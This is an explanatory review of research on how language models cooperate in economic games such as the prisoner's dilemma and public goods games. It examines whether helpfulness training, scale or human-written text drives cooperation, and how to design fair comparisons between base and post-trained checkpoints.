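# Helpfulness training and scale as sources of cooperation in language models

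## The question, the games and the stages of training

Researchers study how large language models treat other players by having them play games from economics, in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, chat models often cooperate more than people do, even though a player who cared only about its own points in that round would never cooperate. The cooperation may come with general capability, which tends to grow with a model's size. It may come from the human writing used in initial training, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

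In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) uses a version in which both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect for this reason, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A player's cooperation rate is the share of its decisions in which it cooperates.

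Fontana and colleagues tested three chat models, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in games of 100 rounds, and ran each game 100 times. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from zero to one across games. All three models mostly defected against hostile opponents, but they responded differently to friendlier ones. Llama 2 shifted towards cooperation once the opponent cooperated in about 60 to 70 per cent of rounds. GPT-3.5's cooperation increased more gradually and never became total. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time until the opponent cooperated in every round, when its rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

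The title's phrase "nicer than humans" applies to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The comparison uses published experiments with people, not a matched group who faced the same random opponents. People in those experiments mostly settled on always defecting when conditions were unfavourable, whereas the models tended to cooperate at first and defect permanently once their partner had defected, a strategy called grim trigger. In favourable conditions, people mixed grim trigger with tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 came closest to cooperating unconditionally.

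*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) stays closer to the human experiment it uses as a benchmark. Gao and Raffo gave five small open models the payoffs of that 2022 experiment (4, 3, 1 and 0), labelled the actions blue and yellow, and instructed the models to play as a human decision-maker. People had cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions when they kept the same partner for 100 rounds and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87 per cent. Phi reversed the human pattern, cooperating in 28 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 50 per cent with changing ones. The evidence is thin because there seems to have been only one run of 100 rounds per model and condition, and it is unclear from the name "Gemma 7B" whether that model had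 any assistant training. Still, the failure to react to a change of partner is at least as striking as the high cooperation rates.

Not all models cooperate, so an explanation of cooperation in language models also has to account for those that rarely do. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through a battery of games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites human averages of about 37 per cent in one-shot dilemmas, but the comparison is rough because the models played ten rounds. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 234 participants in which GPT-5.2, facing human partners, opened cooperatively and rarely defected first.

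### What repetition and larger groups change

Most of these experiments repeat the game, which changes how a selfish player should play. Suppose each round has a probability δ of being followed by another, and the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 points now and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So with these payoffs, a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate if the game is more likely than not to continue. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) stated a 99 per cent chance of another round in their prompts, though their payoffs varied from game to game.

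Repeating the game makes cooperation possible, but Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) point out in *Predicting Human Cooperation* that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating alone with a partner who always defects. They assembled 168,386 human decisions from many experiments and found that the level of cooperation varied a good deal with the set-up, so there is no single human rate to compare a model with.

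A known final round weakens the case for cooperating. A selfish player defects in the last round because nothing follows it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fontana and colleagues told their models there would be 100 rounds, and Affonso announced ten. The random opponents in *Nicer Than Humans* also did not respond to the model's moves. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, defecting earns an average of 1 + 4p points a round and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting was always the better choice. A model had no evidence of this at the outset, but one that never tried defecting against a constant cooperator finished with 300 points instead of a possible 500.

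The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each player chooses whether to keep an endowment or contribute it to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) placed models in groups of four with 100 points each. Suppose the multiplier is 2. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 400 becomes 800 and each player gets 200. If one player contributes nothing, the pool of 300 becomes 600 and each player gets 150, but the one who kept the original 100 finishes with 250. If nobody contributes, each player finishes with 100.

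In this game, a contributor gets back 2/4 = 0.5 of each point contributed. Economists call this fraction the marginal per-capita return, the multiplier r divided by the group size n. As long as r is above 1 and below n, each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. Liu and colleagues varied the return between 0.4 and 0.8. The contributor's net loss per point therefore ranged from 0.6 down to 0.2, so the results can show whether a model responds to the size of that loss.

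### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. It will continue a story from its opening, but after the rules of a game it may produce a move, more rules, or commentary on the rules.

Everything after that stage is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from examples of answers a good assistant would give. Preference optimisation follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the rating model and trains the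 model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Together, these steps produce the assistant persona, the polite and helpful character that users meet by default.

Many developers now add reasoning training, which typically rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The resulting reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. This stage need not reward agreeableness, which makes it harder to discuss "post-training" as a single treatment. Liu and colleagues use the label "Aligned" for a stage of preference or reward training that follows SFT in each of seven model families. In OLMo 3 that stage is DPO on an instruction-following assistant, while in DeepSeekMath it is reinforcement learning on a model for mathematics. Shifts in cooperation after these two stages may therefore have different causes.

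Each saved stage of training is a checkpoint, and the series of checkpoints trained from one base model is a lineage. Lineages with public checkpoints let researchers vary the training while holding the base model fixed. Because each stage builds on the one before, comparing the base model with a late checkpoint shows only the combined effect of all the training in between. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation of its own comparison of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning checkpoints.

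### Willingness and skill

A high cooperation rate can come from two properties. Cooperative disposition is a tendency to choose the cooperative action. Cooperative competence is the ability to reach and maintain mutually good outcomes, which includes telling cooperators from defectors. One sign of competence is reciprocity, which means cooperating more after a partner cooperates than after the partner defects.

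The cooperation rate alone cannot distinguish goodwill from skill. In the experiments in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, regardless of the benefits and costs of cooperation or the number of neighbours each player had. That rate could reflect moderate goodwill, but random choice would also produce it. GPT-3.5 showed little skill at cooperating, because it did not respond when cooperation became more worthwhile.

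Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play an opponent that always defected, and it learned to defect within five to ten rounds. When its prompt contained the full record of play, however, it drifted back towards cooperation, and after round 50 it was cooperating fully, even though its opponent never had. The effect disappeared when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. The researchers suspect a combination of a bias towards positive words and difficulty extracting information from long prompts. If they are right, some of the apparent generosity in such games comes from misreading the prompt. To check for more basic misreadings, they quizzed the models on the rules, the history and the score. Accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, but a model can answer such questions correctly and still use the information poorly.

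Post-training could act on either property. *Traces of Social Competence* examines whether post-training works as a "cooperative pressure" on perspective-taking. It uses false-belief tests, which check whether a model can track what somebody wrongly believes. Post-training improved accuracy overall, though the gains depended on features of the task. A model that gets better at modelling its partner may play differently without becoming more willing to cooperate.

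Strategic cooperation is hardest to tell apart from unconditional cooperation in self-play, where copies of one model play each other. In Gao and Raffo's fixed-partner game, Qwen cooperated in every round and scored 300 points, compared with a human average of 212.2. A strategic player and a program that always prints "blue", the cooperative choice, would both have scored 300. They differ in exploitability, which is how much a player loses, and its partner gains, when the partner defects on purpose.

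### Helpful to whom?

The word "helpful" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean being agreeable to whoever the model deals with, including the other player, or carrying out the instructions of the model's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The two coincide in ordinary chat, where the user gives the instructions and is the only other party, but they can conflict in a game.

Most of the experiments above told the model to maximise its points. Fontana and colleagues instructed their models to get "the highest possible number of points in the long run", and Gao and Raffo likewise asked for maximum total points. Under such a prompt, a model that is helpful in the sense of being obedient should defect whenever defection earns more, while one that is helpful in the sense of being agreeable should cooperate and accept the loss. Helpfulness training could therefore raise or lower cooperation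 in the prisoner's dilemma, and a low cooperation rate under a points-maximising prompt may mean that the training succeeded.

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 persona prompts, which tell the model what kind of player to be. One of their cooperative personas was "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork", and one of their neutral control prompts was "You are a helpful assistant." The control group played much like the cooperative group. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional reciprocity may be the default behaviour of these models. This is plausible, but because the word "helpful" appears in both a cooperative and a control prompt, it is hard to tell whether the control group's behaviour came from the model's default or from the prompt.

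### Three accounts and what they predict

On the capability account, a stronger model cooperates because it follows the rules better, keeps track of its partner and recognises that mutual cooperation brings a higher payoff over time. But it also recognises that defection dominates in a single round. The account therefore predicts that cooperation will increase with capability only in games where cooperating raises the model's own payoff, and will decrease in the others.

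The post-training account attributes cooperation to the assistant persona. In its usual form, "helpful" means agreeable, and the account predicts that later checkpoints cooperate more than the base model. If "helpful" means obedient, the account instead predicts that post-trained models follow whatever goal the prompt sets, including selfish ones.

The third account is that models cooperate because people do, and because people write about fairness, trust and keeping faith. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports a suggestive case. In a one-shot dilemma framed as an exchange between friends, GPT-4's stated reason for cooperating was that it would have no later chance to repair its reputation, so its single choice would stand as a sign of the friendship's values. A person might say the same, but in game theory the lack of a later round is a reason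 to defect. However, GPT-4 had also been through extensive post-training, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. Human text also includes economics textbooks that prove defection correct.

| What the researcher varies | Capability | Post-training | Norms from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Little change once base and tuned models understand the game equally well | A clear shift at SFT or preference optimisation | The base model already cooperates, at rates like those of people |
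| Size | A steady trend, whose direction depends on the payoffs | Little trend if the training recipe stays the same; differences between developers | Larger base models reproduce human patterns more closely |
| Reasoning | Choices move towards what the payoffs favour | Depends on what the reasoning training rewarded | Cooperation persists where the reasoning draws on norms of fairness |
| Persona | Modest effect while payoffs stay fixed | Cooperation drops when the prompt replaces the assistant persona | Play follows the kind of person or relationship in the prompt, even in a base model |

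The accounts are compatible. Affonso proposes that larger models have more capacity to represent cooperative norms from their pretraining text, while each developer's post-training shifts the balance between cooperative and competitive aims. This fits the data, but the data come from released models that differ in size, pretraining text and post-training at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate.

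Early attributions of cooperation to RLHF have the same gap. Phelps and Russell compared three releases of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023. In the November release, altruistic personas kept cooperating at high rates even with partners who defected. Phelps and Russell took this as evidence that RLHF can improve a model's grasp of altruism, but all three releases were already chat models, so the comparison includes no model without such training. They also credit the original text corpus with making persona prompts work at all.

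*M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on odd model behaviour, draws the opposite conclusion on no better evidence. It describes the cooperative default as "not purely RLHF" because two small models run locally, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B, cooperated in every round of ten matches each, while Llama 3.1 8B reached mutual cooperation in only 52.8 per cent of rounds. But a small model may have had plenty of post-training, so its cooperation does not rule out post-training as the cause. *M-CARE* acknowledges that isolating the contribution of RLHF would require comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Liu and colleagues have since compared base and tuned checkpoints in seven lineages and found that they differ in measured cooperation.

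## How to compare models fairly in games

To test whether a factor such as assistant training changes cooperation, a researcher has to hold the rest of the experiment fixed. This is harder with language models than with people, because a model's choice can depend on details that game theory treats as irrelevant, such as the letter that stands for an action. The researcher has to choose the payoffs, the action names, the prompt format, the number of rounds, the opponent and the method for extracting the model's answer. A careless choice on any of these can produce a difference between models that is unrelated to cooperation.

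### The game and its payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is a good starting point because self-interest cannot explain cooperation in a single round. But one set of payoffs is not enough, because some changes to the payoffs, such as reducing what a player gives up by cooperating, should affect a player who understands the game, and others should not.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the units. If 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 50, 30, 10 and 0, defection still earns more whichever move the other player makes. A selfish player facing a grim-trigger partner also still needs the same chance of another round for cooperation to earn as much as defection, because (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) and (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) both equal 1/2.

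*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multiplying every payoff by the same factor changes how models play. The prompt stated payoffs as penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector against 10 for the cooperator. The study multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Five commercial models each played against themselves for ten rounds, in five languages, with a line in the prompt telling each player that it was cooperative or selfish. In total, there were 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

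| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across the ten scales | Highest | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Chance alone will make a model's highest rate exceed its lowest. To account for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recomputed the range (the highest rate minus the lowest) each time. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the real one, and for Claude only a handful did.

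The ranking of models, like their cooperation rates, depends on the scale of the numbers in the game. Grok's lowest rate is below every other model's lowest and its highest is above every other model's highest, so a researcher using one scale would call it the least cooperative of the five, and a researcher using another would call it the most cooperative. Averaging over models hides this problem. The pooled rate moved by only 15.4 points, because some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew while Qwen became slightly less so.

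The cause is unclear. Most of the change in cooperation rates came at or below the original scale, where some payoffs are fractions. Fractions are rarer in text and models break them into tokens differently, which may have affected the results. The story and the persona line also stayed the same while the penalties shrank, so they may have influenced the models more. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, so these rates do not describe the models' default behaviour. Whatever the cause, a comparison needs several payoff scales, and a difference between two models means little if it is smaller than the changes in their own rates across scales.

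Even stating the payoffs as numbers can change models' choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) describes dilemmas as realistic scenarios, with and without explicit payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which both players lose badly if neither gives way, adding the payoffs raised the share of self-interested equilibrium choices by 7.7 points across 14 models and lowered the share of choices that were best for the players jointly by 10.6 points.

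### Names for the actions

The words "Cooperate" and "Defect" can themselves trigger cooperation, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Neutral action names reduce this risk. Gao and Raffo called the actions "blue" and "yellow", and left out the game's name and any mention of prison so that a model would be less likely to recognise the textbook case. Han and colleagues used Option A and Option B but kept the story of a criminal interrogation, which reveals the game to any model that has read about it.

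Neutral names can also introduce bias. Suppose a model picks the letter A 70 per cent of the time, whatever A means. It will show 70 per cent cooperation if A is the cooperative action and 30 per cent if B is. Averaging the two versions gives 50 per cent, and the gap between them reveals the bias. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar check, in which the labels were swapped and then replaced by Z and Y. Based on the results, the paper describes the bias as a preference for a letter, not for whichever option came first.

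The order of the options can also affect results. In *GT-HarmBench*'s coordination game, where players must pick the same option without talking, models succeeded 85 per cent of the time with explicit payoffs, but lost 10.5 points on average when the options appeared in random order. Many experiments don't vary the order. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that its main experiment always used A and B, in that order, and kept the payoff lines in a fixed sequence.

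### Reading out the answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A researcher can use these probabilities to calculate the model's cooperation rate as p(C) / (p(C) + p(D)), where p(C) and p(D) are the probabilities of the action names for cooperating and defecting. The researcher can also let the model write an answer and find the action in the text.

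The formula gives a cooperation rate even when the model is unlikely to name either action. With p(C) = 0.02 and p(D) = 0.01, it gives 67 per cent cooperation, although the model would print something else 97 per cent of the time. Researchers should therefore check the total probability of the action names before interpreting the ratio.

The same probabilities can also give very different cooperation rates, depending on how the rate is calculated. On 100 prisoner's dilemma prompts, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama 3 8B gave "Defect" an average of 60.7 per cent of the total probability it assigned to the two action names. Averaging the probabilities gives a cooperation rate of 39.3 per cent. Taking the likelier name each time gives zero, because "Defect" was more likely on every prompt. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that favours likelier tokens, would give about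 35 per cent on a prompt with exactly those average probabilities. Each method is valid, but a comparison is fair only if it uses the same one for every model.

Base models are better scored by the probability they give each option, and chat models by the text they write. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers traditionally ranked option probabilities for base models because these models follow instructions so poorly that their free text is often impossible to interpret. For chat models, however, the first token can be a bad guide to the answer, since a reply may open with a pleasantry or a refusal. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the two methods on multiple-choice questions and reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, and are more sensitive to the prompt's format. Neither paper is about games, but their reasons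 apply to any task with a short list of answers.

Measuring the base model by its probabilities and the chat model by its text would mix the effect of training with the effect of the method. Applying both methods to both models is safer, because it shows whether the conclusion holds under each. Liu and colleagues instead used one method for every checkpoint, including base models, which had to write a rationale and then select an action label.

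Written answers also require a rule for unusable responses. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection, and required that such cases stay at or below 2 per cent. This rule is harmless with commercial chat models, but a base model might fail far more often. If it gave no usable answer in 30 per cent of rounds and cooperated in half of the rest, its recorded cooperation rate would be 35 per cent instead of 50. Post-training would then seem to raise cooperation even if it had only taught the model to answer.

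### The prompt format for base and chat models

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the system's instructions, the user's turns and the assistant's turns. Base models are not trained on this template, but chat models may behave oddly without it. Llama 3 8B defected in almost every round of the actual games that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran, which used the template, but the prompts behind the 39.3 per cent figure omitted it.

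Two comparisons are defensible. Giving each model its native format shows how people would normally use it, and giving both models the same format isolates the effect of training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) made both comparisons with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, to test which model in each pair better predicts what people do. The test used 10,050 human decisions: 1,788 in bargaining over a sum of money, 3,180 by buyers deciding whether to believe a seller, 1,182 in price negotiations, and 3,900 in ten-round matrix games, half of them prisoner's dilemmas.

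At each decision, the prompt contained the rules and the history so far, and ended with the opening of a structured data field so that the next token would be the decision. With an unstructured ending, the probability on decision tokens fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. The model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices was counted as the winner.

When each model received prompts in its native format, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. Base models won 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the matrix games. They still won by 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The template therefore cannot by itself explain the result, although the lower ratios suggest that format contributed to it. Changing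 the wording of the prompts made little difference. Across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including some that described the player as selfish or fair-minded, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

The count of wins calls for caution because it covers only 235 of the 480 possible comparisons (120 pairs in four kinds of game) and doesn't measure how large each win was. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair if either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the decision tokens, or if neither predicted people reasonably well. Base models stayed ahead under other cut-offs. In the matrix games, the typical advantage in correlation was only 0.04 among the smallest models and 0.11 among the largest.

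More importantly for cooperation, a model can predict human choices well without playing as people do. A correlation measures whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices, not whether they are at the same level. Suppose people cooperate 30 per cent of the time in one situation and 40 per cent in another. A model that predicts 80 and 90 per cent tracks the difference perfectly, but if it played with those probabilities, it would cooperate more than twice as often as people do. A model that always defected, which is the equilibrium choice in a single round, would play consistently but be useless for predicting people's choices. The 213 wins therefore suggest that base models retain more information about how people react to each other, but don't show whether they cooperate more or less than their post-trained versions.

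In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger collection of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They scored each model by the probability it gave to people's actual responses, which does penalise it for getting the level wrong. Post-trained models did worse in every domain, including economic games, though the largest losses were in language tasks and reasoning. The effects were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The post-trained models' greater predictability does not fully explain these effects, since they also guessed people's most likely choices less accurately. Binz and colleagues got their best results without a chat template, even for models that have one.

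Their work is less independent of Shapira and colleagues' than it looks, because both teams used the same human data for repeated two-player games and the same large set of one-shot games. Their work also concerns only prediction.

### One round or many

Shapira and colleagues' result reverses when there is no history of earlier play. On 2,416 one-shot games with about 93,000 human decisions, the post-trained model predicted people better in 57 of 71 pairs, and the count was the same for prisoner's dilemmas alone. The reversal also appears within longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted people better in 61 comparisons and worse in 32, but from the second round on they were better in 4 and worse in 82.

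Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training shifts models' predictions towards how people ought to act, so the models predict people well when they play close to textbook theory but poorly once they start to retaliate and repair cooperation. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to equilibrium play in the one-shot games. Familiarity may also explain why the models did well in these games, since textbooks are full of them. Either way, general damage from post-training is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made predictions worse in every type of game.

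A fair comparison needs both one-shot and repeated games, reported separately. One-shot games remove reputation and revenge, and repeated games show how a model uses them. In repeated games, every model must get the same information about when the game ends. Liu and colleagues stopped recording after 200 rounds but never announced that limit, so no model could plan for a last round. Every model must also see the same number of past rounds, since *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows that the length of the visible history can change cooperation.

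Repetition also complicates the statistics, because rounds within a game depend on one another. If two copies fall into mutual defection in round 3, the next 97 rounds add almost no information, so one game of 100 rounds is closer to one observation than to 100. Han and colleagues therefore treated the whole game as the unit when they estimated their uncertainty.

### The opponent

Self-play is easy to run and shows what a population of identical models would do. But replacing a base model with its tuned version also replaces its partner, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge of their own design. This changes the whole history that both players respond to, so a small difference in the first few moves can grow into a large difference in the average.

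Fixed opponents avoid this. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a useful design in which a model plays ten rounds against tit for tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, and separately against a copy of itself, with 30 runs of each. Comparing the two settings shows how much interaction between models magnifies the effect of a change in the prompt. Liu and colleagues supplemented self-play with an even tighter control, giving different checkpoints the same written record of past rounds and asking for a single decision, so that only the model differed.

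### What a random player looks like

Every such comparison needs a baseline for a model that has not understood the game. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a player that tosses a fair coin each round and meets a copy of itself cooperates 50 per cent of the time. The four outcomes are equally likely, so it earns an average of (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round. That is three quarters of what each of two constant cooperators earns and more than twice what each of two constant defectors earns. If two players each cooperate with probability q, regardless of history, each earns an average of 1 + 3q − q² points a round.

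Short games make chance harder to rule out. Over ten rounds, a player that decides by coin toss cooperates between three and seven times in 89 per cent of games, so almost any middling result is compatible with chance. A middling cooperation rate is evidence of a disposition only if it changes with the payoffs or the partner's behaviour.

An average cooperation rate can hide large differences between models, as it did in Liu and colleagues' donation game. Each of three players could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. The average cooperation rate of seven base models stayed between 53 and 54 per cent as the total benefit fell from 2.4 to 1.1 times what the giver gave up, and none of the seven gave appreciably more when the benefit was larger. But two of the models almost never gave, two gave more than 95 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 gave in 81 to 93 per cent of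 decisions. Only InternLM2 and Mistral were near the middle, at 41 to 43 and 47 to 50 per cent.

A cooperation rate that stays near 0 or 100 per cent could come from firm selfishness, firm generosity or a fixed preference for one label. Swapping the labels would help to tell these apart.

Reciprocity measures how a player responds to its partner, and is zero for a player that tosses a coin. In self-play, this measure can mislead. If two copies of a player open with the same move and always repeat it, each cooperates whenever its partner has just cooperated and defects whenever its partner has just defected, which looks like perfect reciprocity. Han and colleagues separated repetition from response to the partner by comparing rounds in which the model's own last move was the same. In all five of their models, the tendency to repeat the model's own move was stronger than the response to the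 partner, and Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. Playing against a random opponent avoids this problem because the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's.

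## Comparing models before and after post-training

If post-training makes language models cooperative, an assistant should cooperate more than the base model it came from. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by having base and post-trained checkpoints from seven lineages play seven games. In six of the games, the base models cooperated more on average, which counts against the simplest version of the post-training account. But some of the base models cooperated at nearly the same rate regardless of the game or the payoffs, so they may not have understood what they were playing.

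### Seven lineages and seven games

Each of the seven lineages included a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a later "Aligned" checkpoint. The base models were OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, InternLM2 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B and Qwen3 8B. After post-training, Mistral is called Zephyr, Llama 3.1 is called Tülu 3 and Qwen3 is called Nemotron-Cascade. The Aligned stage used DPO in four lineages, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in DeepSeekMath. None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

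Two of the games are the public goods game and the three-player donation game. The other five work as follows:

- **Common-pool resource game.** Three players take from a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more the group takes. In one setting, three restrained players earn 3.3 points each and three heavy users earn 2.7, but taking more always pays the individual better, whatever the others do.
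- **Volunteer's dilemma.** In one setting, all three players receive 4 points if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer pays 1.5. Volunteering pays only if nobody else does it.
- **Assurance game.** Joining a project pays, for example, 3.6 points if at least two of the three players join and nothing otherwise, while staying out pays 3. Joining is the best choice if enough others join, so the difficulty is coordination, not temptation.
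- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over 10 points, which then grow. Two trustees decide at the same time whether they would return a share.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim an amount. If the claims match, both players get what they claimed. If not, both get the lower claim, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher. In one setting, two claims of 9 earn 9 points each, but a claim of 8 against 9 earns 9.7 and leaves the other player with 6.3.

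The study used 84 payoff settings across the seven games. In every setting, each checkpoint made 20 one-shot decisions and played ten repeated games of 200 rounds each against copies of itself. In five of these games the prompt showed at most the last two rounds, and in the other five it showed at most the last 40.

### Cooperation by stage

The table gives average cooperation with 40 visible rounds. Each range covers four values of the game's main payoff, such as the return on a contribution or the cost of volunteering. For the traveler's dilemma, the figures are average claims on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest).

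| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Common-pool resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
| Donation | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Assurance | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |
| Traveler's dilemma (claims) | 38–41 | 67 | 60–63 |

The trust game shows the same ordering as the other five cooperation games. Across all six, Liu and colleagues found that SFT models cooperated less than base models in 66 of 68 payoff settings, and Aligned models did so in 64. Most of the drop came with SFT. In the donation game, for example, average cooperation fell by about 40 points between the base and SFT checkpoints, and by about 4 more between SFT and Aligned.

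The traveler's dilemma shows the opposite result. Two players who both claim a high amount do better than two who both claim a low one, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, which in theory drives claims down to the minimum. Post-trained models made much higher claims than base models. They may have trusted the other player, or they may have missed the gain from undercutting. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training makes models more competitive in general.

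### Different lineages, different changes

The averages combine lineages that behave very differently. The next table gives each lineage's results, averaged over the four payoff values in the public goods and donation games, again with 40 visible rounds.

| Lineage | Public goods: base, SFT, Aligned | Donation: base, SFT, Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 10%, 7%, 13% | 2%, 0%, 1% |
| SmolLM2 | 100%, 38%, 36% | 100%, 10%, 5% |
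| Mistral/Zephyr | 48%, 54%, 89% | 48%, 27%, 15% |
| Llama 3.1/Tülu 3 | 98%, 38%, 30% | 89%, 14%, 6% |
| InternLM2 | 37%, 39%, 46% | 42%, 31%, 35% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99%, 36%, 4% | 96%, 9%, 4% |
| Qwen3/Nemotron | 16%, 53%, 41% | 1%, 4%, 3% |

In the public goods game, the post-trained ("Aligned") model contributed more than the base model in four of the seven lineages. The overall average fell only because the other three base models contributed almost every time and their post-trained versions did not. In the donation game, the five base models that gave often all gave less after post-training. The other two almost never gave to begin with, so they could hardly give less.

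Liu and colleagues found that differences between lineages accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the gap in cooperation between SFT and base models, in both the public goods game and the common-pool game. Payoffs accounted for the rest. Post-training nearly doubled Zephyr's cooperation in the public goods game but almost eliminated cooperation in DeepSeekMath, so a study of either model alone would have given a misleading picture of its effect.

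### Whether base models understand the games

The high average for base models may reflect weak understanding. To measure how strongly models responded to payoffs, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the cooperation rates in each game and calculated how far it fell from the most to the least favourable payoff value. In the public goods game, the line fell 2.9 points for base models, 9.8 for SFT models and 10.5 for Aligned models. In the assurance game, it fell 0, 7.7 and 12 points, respectively.

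The donation game is a weaker test because the study varied the benefit to the other players but not the giver's cost. A selfish player thinking only about the current round would ignore this change. The post-trained models also barely reacted, with their fitted cooperation falling by about 2 points, though their cooperation was already low.

SmolLM2's results are the clearest sign that a high cooperation rate need not mean goodwill. Its base model cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time in the public goods, common-pool, donation, volunteer's and assurance games, at every payoff value. But in the traveler's dilemma, where high claims benefit both players, its average claim was 4 out of 100. The model may have had a fixed preference for one position in the list of options, since a generous player would have made high claims.

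InternLM2's base model also cooperated at a similar rate in each of those five games, but the rate was lower, between 36 and 44 per cent. After post-training, its rate depended more on the game. The Aligned version cooperated in 80 per cent of decisions in the assurance game, where cooperating pays if others do the same, but in only 35 per cent in the donation game. This looks like a gain in cooperative competence, and it raised cooperation in the first game while lowering it in the second.

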